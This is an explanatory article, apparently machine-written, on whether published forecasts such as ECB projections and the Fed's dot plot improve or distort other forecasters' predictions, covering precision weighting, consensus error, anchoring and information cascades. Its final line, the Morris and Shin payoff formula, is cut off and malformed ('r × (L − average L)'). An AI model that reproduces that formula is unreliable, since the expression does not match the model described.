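# Do published forecasts help or mislead other forecasters?

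## How one forecast can change another

Central banks, international organisations and forecasting websites publish forecasts of inflation, economic growth, company earnings and much else. Leading AI companies publish dates by which they expect their systems to reach some new ability. Other people who forecast the same things have usually seen the published figure before they settle on their own. A *published forecast* is any forecast that others can see before they make or revise theirs. Seeing one may make each forecaster more or less accurate, and the accuracy of their average forecast may change in the same direction or the opposite one. It may also bring their forecasts closer together or move them further apart.

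On 10 September 2026, the staff of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, published a new forecast, called a *projection*. It put euro area inflation at 2.5% in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB raises rates again as Middle East conflict drives inflation pressures* (2026). Some weeks later, a panel of outside economists answered the ECB's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, which also asks about inflation in 2027. Their average answer in July had been 2.2%. A panel member who still thought 2.2% was about right would have to decide whether to answer 2.2%, 2.5% or something in between.

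### How far to move

The standard answer comes from Bayes' rule, and it turns on how good each source is. The economist has some *private information*: things that one forecaster knows or has worked out and the others have not, such as a better model of rents. Call the estimate that rests on it x, and call the published forecast P. Suppose that both are right on average and that their errors are unrelated. The *precision* of a source is one divided by the variance of its error, so small typical misses mean high precision. The most accurate mixture weights each source in proportion to its precision:

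forecast = w × P + (1 − w) × x, where w = precision of P ÷ (precision of P + precision of x)

If the central bank typically misses by one percentage point and the economist by two, the error variances are 1 and 4, the precisions are 1 and 0.25, and w is 0.8. Real inflation forecasts have smaller errors, but only the ratio matters here. The economist should move four-fifths of the way to the central bank's projection and forecast 2.44%. This shift is not bias, because anyone who learns that a better-informed forecaster disagrees should move toward that forecast, and most of the way if the other forecaster is much better informed.

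A forecaster's move towards another forecast is biased when it is larger than the relative precision of their information justifies. *Anchoring* is being pulled towards a number by more than the information in it warrants. *Herding* is placing a forecast closer to other forecasts than one's own information warrants, perhaps deliberately, since being wrong alone can be worse for a professional than being wrong along with others. Researchers often use "herding" more loosely. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019), a study of company earnings forecasts, uses it to mean giving less weight to private information and more to public information, even when forecasters still trust their own information too much.

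Researchers can test whether forecasters misweight information without knowing the true precisions. Da and Huang use a method from earlier work on stock analysts, which regresses the errors of many past forecasts on their distances from the public number. If the correct weight on private information is h and the forecaster actually uses k, the slope is 1 − h/k. In the example, h is 0.2. An economist who uses 0.4 produces a slope of 0.5, so on average half of each departure from the public number is error. One who uses 0.1 produces a slope of −1 and should have departed twice as far.

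One problem with the benchmark in practice is that it becomes less precise as it ages. The ECB's June 2026 projection put inflation for that year at 3.0%, while the average in the July survey was 2.7%. The ECB (2026) attributed the gap to the survey's later cut-off date, which allowed it to reflect a fall in energy prices. Within weeks, forecasters had reason to give the projection less weight.

The errors are also usually correlated, because the central bank and the economist read much of the same data. The economist's own estimate therefore adds less to the projection. With the error variances above, a correlation of 0.25 between the two errors cuts the correct weight on x from 0.2 to 0.125, and a correlation of 0.5 cuts it to zero. At that point, a forecaster who cares only about accuracy copies the published number. Identical forecasts can therefore come from people who are all using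 their information correctly.

### Better forecasters, worse average

Most users of forecasts look at an average over a group. That average is the *consensus*, a word that implies no agreement among the members (some surveys use the median instead). *Dispersion* is how far the forecasts lie from one another, measured here as their variance around the consensus. An exact identity ties the two to accuracy:

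squared error of the consensus = average squared error of the individuals − dispersion

Each forecaster's error is their distance from the consensus plus the consensus's own error. When we square this and average over the group, the cross term vanishes because distances from an average sum to zero. The average squared error therefore equals the dispersion, which is the average squared distance from the consensus, plus the consensus's squared error. For example, if three people forecast 2, 3 and 4 and the outcome is 2, their squared errors are 0, 1 and 4, which average 1.67. This equals the dispersion of 0.67 plus the squared error of 1 for the consensus forecast of 3.

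Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, reject the conclusion that groups should spread out their forecasts, because nobody can change dispersion while holding individual errors fixed. They examined forecasts of nominal US output from 1968 to 2019 in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey, which had about 37 forecasters a round, and found that wider dispersion went with larger consensus errors. This is what one would expect if forecasters both disagree more and make larger errors in quarters that are hard to predict. The spread of forecasts, wide or narrow, is therefore not a sign of quality unless one also knows how individual errors changed.

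A published forecast changes both terms at once, and the two changes can have opposing effects, as the following example shows. Ten forecasters each have a private signal, with independent errors of variance 4. If nothing is published, each forecaster reports their own signal. Each forecast then has an expected squared error of 4, and averaging the ten gives a consensus with an expected squared error of 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4.

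Now an authority publishes a forecast with error variance 1, and all ten forecasters give it the correct weight of 0.8. Each forecaster's expected squared error falls from 4 to 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, which is lower than the authority's 1. The variance between forecasters, the part of the error that is peculiar to each, falls from 4 to 0.16.

The consensus gets worse. Averaging still reduces the private part of the error from 0.16 to 0.016, but it doesn't reduce the 0.64 from the authority's error, which all ten forecasts share. The total is 0.656, up from 0.4. Subtracting dispersion from individual error, as in the identity, gives the same totals. Dispersion in a group of ten is nine-tenths of the variance between forecasters, because each forecast pulls the consensus slightly towards itself. It therefore falls from 3.6 to 0.144, and the consensus error goes from 4 − 3.6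 = 0.4 to 0.8 − 0.144 = 0.656. Individual error fell by 3.2 but dispersion fell by 3.456, so the consensus error rose by 0.256.

Someone who could see all eleven signals would do much better than either. Palley and Soll (2019) study this problem of averages built on common information in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. Their general rule for one shared signal and n private ones is again to weight each by its precision. The eleven precisions add up to 1 + 10 × 0.25 = 3.5, so the best attainable error is 1 ÷ 3.5, or 0.286. The authority's number has a precision of 1, so its weight should also be 0.286, but in the consensus it is 0.8.

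Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, prove that the mean forecast of stock analysts relies too heavily on the information they share, even when no analyst is at fault. A weight of 0.8 on shared information is right for a forecaster with one noisy private signal, but it is too high for the average of ten such forecasters. The average would be more accurate if all ten used 0.286, but each forecaster's own expected error would then rise from 0.8 to about 2.1, so few who are judged on their own record would choose to do this.

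The size of the group determines whether the average forecast becomes more or less accurate. In the figures below, only the number of forecasters changes and the variances stay the same.

| Forecasters | Consensus error, nothing published | Consensus error, forecast published | All signals combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.333 | 0.693 | 0.571 |
| 6 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.656 | 0.286 |
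| 100 | 0.040 | 0.642 | 0.038 |

Publication improves the consensus when there are fewer than six forecasters, worsens it when there are more than six, and makes no difference when there are exactly six. The break-even number is two plus the ratio of the published forecast's precision to a private signal's, which is four here. If an authority's published forecast were sixteen times as precise as a private signal, it would improve the average forecast of any group smaller than eighteen.

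This result depends heavily on the assumption that the ten forecasters' private errors are independent. Real forecasters, who went to similar universities and run similar models, make similar mistakes. If their private errors correlate at 0.25, the unaided consensus of the ten has an error of 1.3, and publication cuts it to 0.692. Publication improves this group's consensus at any correlation above about 0.07. The example proves that better individual forecasts can produce a worse average, but finding out how often they do requires evidence.

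The damage can also be partly reversed, as long as the forecasts still contain the private information. If the authority publishes a forecast of 3.0 and the ten private signals average 2.0, the consensus will be 2.8. A reader who knows the weights can recover the 2.0 and calculate the best combination, 2.29. This moves the consensus away from the published number by about 2.6 times the gap between them. Kim and colleagues propose a similar correction that can be made without knowing the weights. They add a positive multiple of the mean forecast's latest change to the current mean. Palley and Soll would ask each person for their own forecast and their guess at the average of everyone else's, then use the guess to separate shared from private information.

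*Crowding out* is the loss of private information that occurs when forecasters use or gather less of it after a forecast is published. In the example, the ten forecasters still gather private information but use less of it. If they had stopped doing research and copied the authority, each forecast and the consensus would have an error of 1, dispersion would be zero, and there would be no private information to recover.

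### Influence or the same news

All of this assumes we know that the published forecast moved the others, but we usually don't, and the ECB case shows why. The table shows the ECB's September projection between two rounds of the survey. The July answers come from the ECB and the October answers from Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*, a report for Dow Jones. Core inflation excludes energy and food.

| Euro area, % | July survey | September projection | October survey |
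|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation 2026 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Inflation 2027 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Inflation 2028 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Core inflation 2026 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Core inflation 2027 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Core inflation 2028 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Growth 2026 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Growth 2027 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Growth 2028 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The survey ended up closer to the projection than it began in six of the nine rows, and further away in none. The average gap shrank from 0.23 points to 0.10. At first glance, the panel seems to have followed its central bank.

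But much else happened between July and October. Euro area inflation rose from 2.9% in July to 3.3% in August, The Brussels Times reported, with energy prices up 14.3% on the year. AzerNEWS's *ECB forecasters lift 2026, 2027 inflation outlook* attributes the panel's higher inflation forecasts mainly to energy and its indirect effects. Forecasters also expected higher inflation in places where the ECB's view of the euro area hardly matters. In an October Reuters poll of more than 500 economists, summarised in UA.News' *Economists raise inflation forecasts for 31 economies*, 2027 inflation forecasts rose for 31 of 50 countries and regions, including by 0.4 points for India and 0.5 for Brazil.

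Growth is a similar case. Weak first-quarter data, mostly from Ireland, had lowered the panel's July growth forecast for 2026, and Ireland then revised its data up. The ECB noted at the time that part of the panel's cut might reverse mechanically in the next round. So some of the October rise could be expected before the September projection existed.

In July the panel raised its forecast of core inflation for 2026 by 0.2 points. The ECB described the change as "in line with the latest available data" and noted that it brought the panel closer to the June projection. Both statements are true, but the panellists could have copied the projection or responded to the same data without reading it, and the average forecast would look the same either way.

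Three comparisons can help researchers. The simplest is between forecasts made just before a release and those made just after it. A short window excludes most other news, but not news that arrives with the release. On 10 September, for example, the ECB also raised interest rates, and a forecaster might have been reacting to that. A quarterly survey is poorly suited to this comparison because three months of oil prices and inflation data come between rounds.

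Another approach compares countries whose central banks publish projections with countries whose central banks do not. Shared news, such as a change in world oil prices, affects both groups, so it is less likely to explain a difference that appears between them after publication starts. But central banks choose whether to publish, and one that starts may change its whole way of setting policy in the same year, which could also explain the difference.

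The cleanest comparison is to hide the published forecast from people picked at random, as Da and Huang arranged with Estimize, a website that collects earnings forecasts. Everybody then has the same news, but who sees the forecast is random. A central bank cannot hide its published projection from some economists, so evidence of this quality comes from websites and laboratories, and applying it to professional forecasters requires further argument.

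Economists hold four views of how published forecasts affect other forecasters. The first is that others become more accurate by moving towards the published number, because the authority behind it has more staff, more data or advance knowledge of its own plans. The second is that forecasters give the number more weight than its precision justifies, for instance because they gain from agreeing with one another, as in a well-known model by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. The third is that published forecasts do harm by discouraging new research, since a decent number is already available for free. The fourth is that forecasters engage in *anti-herding*, placing their numbers further from the others than their own information justifies, because a forecast that matches everyone else's attracts no attention when it comes true.

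## The view that published forecasts inform other forecasters

The first view requires official forecasters to know something that other forecasters do not, and economists have tested whether they do.

### What the Federal Reserve's staff knew

The best-known evidence comes from forecasts by the staff of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. The staff write a forecast, long known as the Greenbook, before each meeting at which the Fed sets interest rates, and the Fed keeps it secret for five years. *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000) compared these forecasts with commercial ones. Because commercial forecasters could not copy the Greenbook, the comparison measures what they would have gained by seeing it.

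The working-paper version, Romer and Romer (1996), in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, sets out the method. It uses Fed forecasts made between 1965 and 1991 and three commercial sources: the Blue Chip survey of about 50 forecasters, the firm Data Resources, and the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. For each source and each horizon, the authors estimated

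actual inflation − commercial forecast = a + b × (Fed forecast − commercial forecast) + error

The coefficient b is the weight on the Fed's forecast in the best mixture of the two, and 1 − b is the weight on the commercial forecast. Suppose the commercial forecast is 3% and the Fed's is 4%. Leaving aside the constant a, which was usually close to zero, inflation averages 3% if b is 0, 3.5% if b is 0.5, and 4% if b is 1.

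For horizons beyond the current quarter, b was typically between 1 and 1.5, so someone who had both forecasts should have ignored the commercial one. Commercial forecasters may still have known something useful, but the Fed's staff apparently knew it too, and an economist's own estimate deserves no weight when it adds nothing to a better source.

The result held up in several checks. Romer and Romer found that b stayed around one without the data from October 1979 to December 1984, when inflation fell sharply and the Fed foresaw it better than commercial forecasters did. The estimate also changed little when they used a Fed forecast from the month before. Someone who already had two or three commercial forecasts should have given the Fed's no weight for the current quarter, about 0.7 one quarter ahead, and close to one beyond that. The estimates for economic growth varied more, and some were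 well below one.

Romer and Romer concluded that the Fed's staff probably forecast inflation better because they were better at interpreting data that everyone had. The Fed sees some data early, but only by a few days, which cannot help much with inflation a year ahead. It also knows more about its own future decisions, but interest rates take at least three or four quarters to affect inflation, and the Fed's forecasts were already better at one or two quarters. The Fed also tended to forecast more inflation than commercial forecasters did before it raised rates. When it raised its target rate by one percentage point, its inflation forecast for the coming year was on average about a quarter of a point above the commercial ones, although this estimate is imprecise. Inside knowledge of policy would produce the opposite pattern, because staff who knew that rates were about to rise would forecast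 less inflation than outsiders did.

Commercial forecasters seem to have picked up some of this information from the Fed's actions. After a one-point rise in the target rate, they raised their inflation forecasts by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Higher interest rates should reduce inflation, so this upward revision is odd unless forecasters took the rate increase as a sign that the Fed expected higher inflation. The revision was also slightly smaller than the quarter-point gap would justify, which suggests that they were not deferring too much to the central bank. But the economists Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson argue that the same economic news leads the Fed to change rates and private forecasters to change their forecasts, with little information passing from one to the other.

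### Whether the advantage lasted

In *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, D'Agostino and Whelan (2008) repeated the comparison with ten more years of data. They regressed actual inflation on the Fed's forecast and the median forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, without forcing the two weights to add up to one.

| Inflation forecast for | Fed, 1974–1991 | Survey, 1974–1991 | Fed, 1992–2001 | Survey, 1992–2001 |
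|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| One quarter ahead | 1.03 | −0.07 | 0.75 | −0.22 |
| Two quarters ahead | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.92 | −0.05 |
| Three quarters ahead | 1.18 | −0.13 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Four quarters ahead | 1.57 | −0.53 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The Fed kept its lead in near-term forecasts. Four quarters ahead, its weight fell from 1.57 to 0.28, and neither that weight nor the survey's is statistically distinguishable from zero. Inflation had become so stable that the two forecasts together explained only 10% of its variation at that horizon, down from 65%, and 40 quarters of data provide little evidence about which of two weak predictors is better. The Fed's mean squared error for inflation a year ahead was still about a third smaller than the survey's. The decline is clearer for growth, where the Fed's year-ahead forecasts were less accurate than both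 the survey's and a forecast of average growth every quarter.

In *Has the information channel of monetary policy disappeared?*, Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2019) used data from 1984 to 2015 and found that even the Fed's short-horizon advantage in forecasting inflation and growth faded in the early 2000s. In *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, Chudik and Martínez García compared 318 Fed staff forecasts of consumer price inflation over the next four quarters, made between 1980 and 2019, with the Blue Chip average. The mean squared error was 1.63 for the Fed, 1.58 for Blue Chip and 1.54 for a simple average of the two.

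Those three figures are enough to work out the weight each forecast deserved. Averaging the two forecasts reduced the error so little that their errors must have had a correlation of about 0.92. The best mixture then gives the Fed a weight of about 0.4 and Blue Chip 0.6. The inflation measure and the horizon differ from those in Romer and Romer's study, but 0.4 is far below one. It is also well above zero, so outsiders still had a reason to want the Fed's forecast, though the gain was small.

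The Fed's advantage over other forecasters may have declined because it began telling them more, which would support the view that central banks inform other forecasters. Hoesch and colleagues found breaks in the Fed's advantage in the early 1990s and around 2003. The Fed decided to publish the minutes of its meetings in 1993, and in August 2003 it began to include guidance about future policy in its statements. But inflation also became less of a problem and harder to predict over the same years, and the timing alone cannot show which change mattered.

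The accuracy of the secret staff forecasts is also weak evidence of how much weight the Fed's public forecasts deserved. The Fed published some forecasts promptly during these decades, but they came from its policymakers, who had seen the staff's numbers first. In a later paper, Romer and Romer found that the best combination of the two for predicting inflation and unemployment put a weight of essentially one on the staff forecast and zero on the policymakers'. Outsiders, who couldn't see the staff forecast, might still have learned something from the policymakers' version.

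### Why forecasters might follow a central bank

Some central banks publish their main forecasts within weeks, so researchers can test directly whether those forecasts influence others. Hubert (2015), in *Do Central Bank Forecasts Influence Private Agents?*, studied five of these banks and considered three reasons why private forecasters might follow them: the central bank may forecast better, it may have different information, or its forecast may signal what it wants and what it will do.

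The second reason can justify following a forecaster who is less accurate. Suppose that an economist's errors have a variance of 1, the central bank's errors have a variance of 2, and the two are uncorrelated. The economist should still give the bank's forecast a weight of one-third, which cuts the variance of the economist's error to 0.67. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the correct weight falls to about 0.18 and the gain almost disappears. Both reach zero at a correlation of about 0.71.

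An earlier version under the same title, Hubert (2011), describes the test in detail. It covers 1999 to 2007 in Sweden, the United Kingdom, Canada, Switzerland and Japan, and takes private forecasts from the averages in a commercial survey. Hubert estimated how the private forecast for a given period depended on three things:

private forecast now = a + b × central bank's forecast last quarter + c × private forecast last quarter + d × news since then + error

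He measured news as the difference between the latest actual figure and last quarter's forecast of it. He used the central bank's forecast from the previous quarter so that private forecasters could have read it. A positive b means that private forecasters moved towards the central bank's forecast by more than their own earlier forecast and the news would predict. He also ran the regression in reverse to see whether central banks were following private forecasters.

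In the 2015 article, central bank inflation forecasts influenced private ones in all five countries, and the influence did not come from better forecasting. The 2011 version found influence only in Sweden, the United Kingdom and Japan. It also found that Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, forecast inflation better than private forecasters did, and attributed part of the Riksbank's influence to this. The results changed enough between versions that findings for any single country call for some caution. In both versions, however, British and Japanese forecasters followed central banks that were no more accurate than they were, and the 2011 version found no robust evidence that private forecasts influenced central bank ones.

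The Japanese result has some independent support. Ippei Fujiwara concluded in 2005 that the Bank of Japan influenced private forecasts, and Hubert cites that study as consistent with his own. In the 2011 version, Japan was also the only one of the five countries where the influence was robust for both growth and inflation forecasts. The Bank of Japan publishes its policymakers' forecasts rather than its staff's, so they may reveal more about the policymakers' intentions.

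But anchoring would also produce influence without superior accuracy. If forecasters move towards an official number because it is prominent, b will be positive whether or not the number contains information they lacked. This seems to have happened in Britain, where private forecasters responded to the Bank of England's previous forecast but not to the news that had arrived since. Hubert himself took this as a sign of inefficient forecasting.

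Comparing accuracy cannot show whether a published forecast is useful to other forecasters, because a less accurate forecast can still deserve some weight. Hubert also used regressions to estimate how much each forecast added to the other, but he counted the central bank's forecast as adding information only if its weight was close to 1 and larger than the private forecast's. A forecast that deserved a weight of 0.3 would fail that test, but private forecasters would still be right to follow it a little.

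It would help to use Da and Huang's test, which checks whether forecasters' errors are predictable from their distance to the public number. *Anchored to the Dot Plot* (Engstrom, 2026) applies a similar test to the Fed's projections of its own interest rate, which the Fed has published since 2012 in a chart known as the dot plot. At many horizons the projections were more accurate than surveys of private forecasters, so some reliance on them made sense. But the Fed updates them only once a quarter. In the surveys the paper examines, forecast errors were systematically related to the gap between current forecasts and the Fed's earlier projections, which suggests that forecasters gave old projections too much weight and reacted too slowly to new data. The projections therefore seem to have informed forecasters at first, but misled them somewhat as they became outdated.

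### Forecasts and statements of intent

The dot plot is an unusual forecast because the people who make it also set the interest rate. Unlike a weather service, which has no influence over the rain, a central bank controls its own interest rate almost completely and has partial control over inflation a year or two ahead. Its projection is therefore part forecast and part statement of intent. It deserves weight as a forecast if the bank understands the world well, and as a statement of intent if the bank is able and willing to do what it says. A good record of predicting things outside its control is little guide to whether the bank will carry out its plans.

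A reader also needs to know what the projection assumes. Suppose a central bank has an inflation target of 2% and projects inflation of 3% in two years' time if interest rates stay where they are, and each percentage point added to rates lowers inflation by half a point by then. To hit its target, the bank must raise rates by two points. An outsider who trusts it to do so should forecast inflation of 2% and higher interest rates. Anyone who copies the 3% has mistaken what would happen without a rate rise for what the bank expects to happen. If the bank had based its projection on the interest rates it actually planned, it would have published 2%, and copying would have been correct.

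Hubert's sample includes both kinds of projection. The Swiss and Japanese central banks assumed constant interest rates, and so did the Riksbank until October 2005. The Bank of England published one version with constant rates and another with the rates financial markets expected. From February 2007 the Riksbank used its own planned path and published it. The Bank of Canada also used its own path but did not publish it.

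Signals of intent are a poor explanation for much of the influence that Hubert found. He looked no further than four quarters ahead because interest rates take about 18 to 24 months to have their full effect on inflation. Learning the central bank's plans should therefore have little effect on a forecast of inflation two quarters away. Yet in the 2011 version, the influence was strongest at very short horizons. Different information or anchoring is the likelier explanation at those horizons, unless the bank's plans change prices quickly by changing what people expect.

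### When the forecasters make the outcome

A projection that enough people believe can partly bring about its own outcome, because firms that expect inflation may raise their prices now. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2020), in *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections*, built a small laboratory economy where this could happen. They recruited 168 students and divided them into 24 groups of seven. Each group played two rounds of 30 periods. In every period, the students forecast the next period's inflation and output gap (how far production is above or below its normal level). A computer fed the group's median forecasts into a standard model of the economy, which determined current inflation, output and interest rates. Each percentage point of error halved the points a student could earn for that forecast.

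Six groups received no projections. Another six saw the central bank's projection of interest rates, and six saw its projections of inflation and the output gap. Both sets of projections assumed that people form expectations rationally. The last six groups saw projections of inflation and the output gap that assumed people partly extrapolate from the recent past, as students in earlier experiments had done. All the students had the model's equations and the current shock to the economy, so a perfectly rational student would have learned nothing new from the projections that assumed rational expectations.

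The rational projections of inflation and output helped anyway. Students' forecasts became more accurate and closer together, and students kept using the projections even after the central bank had made large errors. Interest rate projections helped only when shocks were mild, probably because inferring inflation from an interest rate takes some work. The backward-looking projections did harm. The central bank had tried to make them realistic about how people think, but they encouraged the behaviour it had assumed. Many students copied them directly, others expected even higher inflation in response, and both the errors in inflation forecasts and the variability of inflation rose.

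Hubert's three explanations leave out a reason these students had to follow the central bank. If most of the group will use the projection, inflation will depend on it, so each student forecasts best by using it too. The projection then helps students predict the other forecasters, even when it adds no information about the economy. In another laboratory study, *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, people trusted projections significantly less when they were forecasting alone and had no need to anticipate others, which supports this reading. How far this applies to professionals is uncertain, because a panel of economists does not determine a country's inflation the way the seven students determined theirs. But the households and firms that do determine it may be reading the same projection.

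Households start with much less information than those students had. The economists Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber surveyed nearly 20,000 Americans for *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (2022). They asked people for their inflation forecasts and then gave randomly chosen groups different information, including the Fed's own inflation forecast, its 2% target and the text of its latest policy statement. People who saw the Fed's forecast moved towards it. Reading the policy statement changed expectations by about as much on average as learning the target. Many households apparently didn't know even roughly what inflation rate the Fed was aiming for, which any professional forecaster knows.

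## The view that published forecasts get too much weight

Private forecasters gave the Fed's interest rate projections too much weight as newer data made the projections outdated. Three mechanisms could produce this kind of overweighting. With psychological anchoring, each forecaster misjudges how informative the published number is. In an information cascade, each forecaster uses the evidence correctly, but the group loses its members' private information. Forecasters who want their forecasts to be close to one another's may also knowingly publish something other than their best estimate.

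### Anchoring

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known demonstration of anchoring. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of people to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median answer was 25 in the group whose number was 10, and 45 in the group whose number was 65. The 55-point difference between the numbers moved the median by 20 points, or 36% of the difference, when it should not have moved it at all. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

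People can also anchor on a number they worked out themselves. In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for students shown 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for students shown the same numbers in reverse order. The right answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. An economist who starts from the central bank's projection and adjusts it for her own view of rents might also change it too little.

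The wheel experiment is convincing because the number was random and so deserved no weight. People who moved towards it were not responding to information, and they gained nothing by agreeing with it. A published forecast, by contrast, usually deserves some weight. Regressions of past errors, like those of Da and Huang, can show that forecasters gave it too much, but they cannot show why.

The evidence on professionals is less clear. Campbell and Sharpe (2009), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, studied forecasts of monthly US data such as retail sales and consumer confidence. Their anchor was the previous month's figure, or the average of the last three, and not a published forecast. They supposed that

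forecast = λ × unbiased forecast + (1 − λ) × past figure

If λ is below one, the forecast stays too close to the past and its error is predictable. Suppose last month's index was 100, an unbiased forecast would be 110, and forecasters put a weight of 0.4 on last month's figure, so λ is 0.6. They will forecast 106, which on average will be 4 points too low. That error is two-thirds of the 6 points by which their forecast differs from last month's figure. In general this ratio is (1 − λ) ÷ λ, and it can be estimated by regressing forecast errors on the differences between the forecasts and the previous month's figures.

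In a 2007 draft of the paper, which used data from the 1990s to 2006, the ratio was significantly positive for eight of ten series. It was 0.71 for consumer confidence, which implies a weight of about 40% on last month's figure, and 0.25 for retail sales, which implies 20%. Bond traders seem to have known about the bias, because in the minutes around a release, yields responded to the unpredictable part of the error but not to the part the regression predicted.

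Campbell and Sharpe warn that forecasters' incentives could produce the same pattern. Averaging could too, because their data are consensus forecasts. If many forecasters each correctly put a weight of 0.2 on last month's figure and 0.8 on their own research, and their research errors are independent, those errors cancel in the average. The consensus then goes 80% of the way from last month's figure to the actual outcome. The remaining 20% is a quarter of the distance the consensus moved, which matches the estimate of 0.25 for retail sales. No forecaster in this example is anchoring, but the consensus still puts too much weight on shared information, as Kim, Lim and Shaw proved for stock analysts.

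Hess and Orbe (2013), in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, went further and called the bias "a statistical artifact". They reasoned that correcting a real bias should improve the forecasts. In their 2011 draft, they tried this on 23 series, using only data available at the time of each forecast. The correction significantly improved the forecasts for two series and significantly worsened them for two others. They argued that the bias appears because the test considers only the past values of each series, while forecasters also use other economic news. For most of the series that seemed biased, they attributed over half of the estimated bias to this extra information.

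That explanation is incomplete. If forecasters made full use of the extra information, nothing they knew could predict their errors, regardless of what the test left out. In Hess and Orbe's formula, extra information raises the estimate essentially when forecasters depart from the historical pattern in the right direction but not by enough, as an average of perfectly rational forecasters would. The failed correction is stronger evidence, since a large and stable bias should have been easy to remove. The question is still disputed, and Birz, Dutta and Yu (2015), in *Exceeding Expectations*, again report anchoring in survey forecasts of economic data. Neither side has tested whether economists anchor on a central bank's projection.

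### Information cascades

Two papers from 1992 showed that rational people can end up ignoring their own evidence. One was by the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and the other was *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. As a simple example, suppose that forecasters announce in turn whether inflation will be above or below 2% next year. The two outcomes are equally likely at the start, and each forecaster has one piece of private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Each forecaster hears the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them.

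The first forecaster follows her evidence, so if she says "above", the second knows her evidence pointed that way. He also says "above" if his own evidence agrees. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and he tosses a coin.

Suppose that both have said "above" and the third forecaster's evidence points to "below". If inflation will be above 2%, the chance of two such announcements is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595, where 0.15 is the chance that the second forecaster had contrary evidence and the coin came up "above". If inflation will be below 2%, the chance is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. The third forecaster had a 0.3 chance of getting her evidence in the first case and a 0.7 chance in the second. Multiplying by these chances gives 0.1785 for "above" and 0.1365 for "below", so "above" still has a probability of 57%, and she is more likely to be right if she says "above" despite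 her own evidence.

The fourth forecaster knows that the third would have said "above" whatever her evidence was. Her announcement therefore tells him nothing new, and he and everyone after him are in the same position as she was. This is an *information cascade*. With these numbers, there is a 96% chance that a cascade has begun after four forecasters. The cascade that eventually forms has a 25% chance of being wrong, so even the thousandth forecaster is right only 75% of the time, compared with 70% if she used her own evidence alone. If the earlier forecasters had published their evidence, she would almost certainly be right.

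A published forecast can start a cascade before anyone else has given one. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) considers a public signal that is slightly more accurate than each person's private one. If an authority that is right 71% of the time publishes first, forecasters whose private signals are right 70% of the time do best by copying it, so all of them are right 71% of the time. Without the authority, the first two would have been right 70% of the time, the third 74% and the thousandth 75%, so the first two gain slightly and everyone after them loses. The loss occurs because the authority is only slightly more accurate than each private signal; one that was right 80% of the time would help everyone.

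Cascades are also easy to break, because even a large one rests on the evidence of the first few people. In the example, one new public report that was right 70% of the time and pointed to "below" would make the next forecaster use her own evidence again. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated the effect of repeated reports when private signals are right 75% of the time. Without reports, the thousandth person had a 0.81 probability of being in a correct cascade. An average of ten reports per thousand people raised this to 0.98. The calculation assumes that the reports' errors are independent, but the errors in successive projections from one central bank are not.

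Most economic forecasts are numbers, and this makes cascades much less likely. A forecaster with contrary evidence can move from 2.5% to 2.4%, and others can work out what she knows from the size of the move. According to the 2021 survey, cascades do not occur if even a small change in private evidence changes what a person does. Banerjee's model is an exception because it rewards only an exact match. People copy an earlier choice because it may be exactly right, and if it is, even a slightly different number would get no reward.

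Rounding can have a similar effect. If the correct weight on an economist's own estimate of 2.2% is 0.1 and the projection is 2.5%, her best forecast is 2.47%. She rounds it to 2.5%, and a colleague who uses the same weight but whose own estimate is 2.8% also publishes 2.5%. In Campbell and Sharpe's draft, the consensus forecast of monthly core inflation was 0.2% in 117 of 176 months. Core inflation hardly varied in those years, so the repeated figure doesn't prove that forecasters copied, but such coarse rounding would hide most disagreements. Cascades are also more plausible for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recession will begin this year, and where forecasters speak one after another. Members of a survey panel usually answer at the same time and see one another's answers only from earlier rounds.

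### The wish to be near others

Forecasters in a cascade want only to be right. In the model of Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, people also want to match one another. Each of a very large number of people chooses an action a, which can be read here as a forecast. The true outcome is θ. Everyone sees the published forecast y, with precision α, and has a private estimate x, with precision β. The errors are independent. Each person's payoff is

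payoff = −(1 − r) × (a − θ)² − r × (L − average L)

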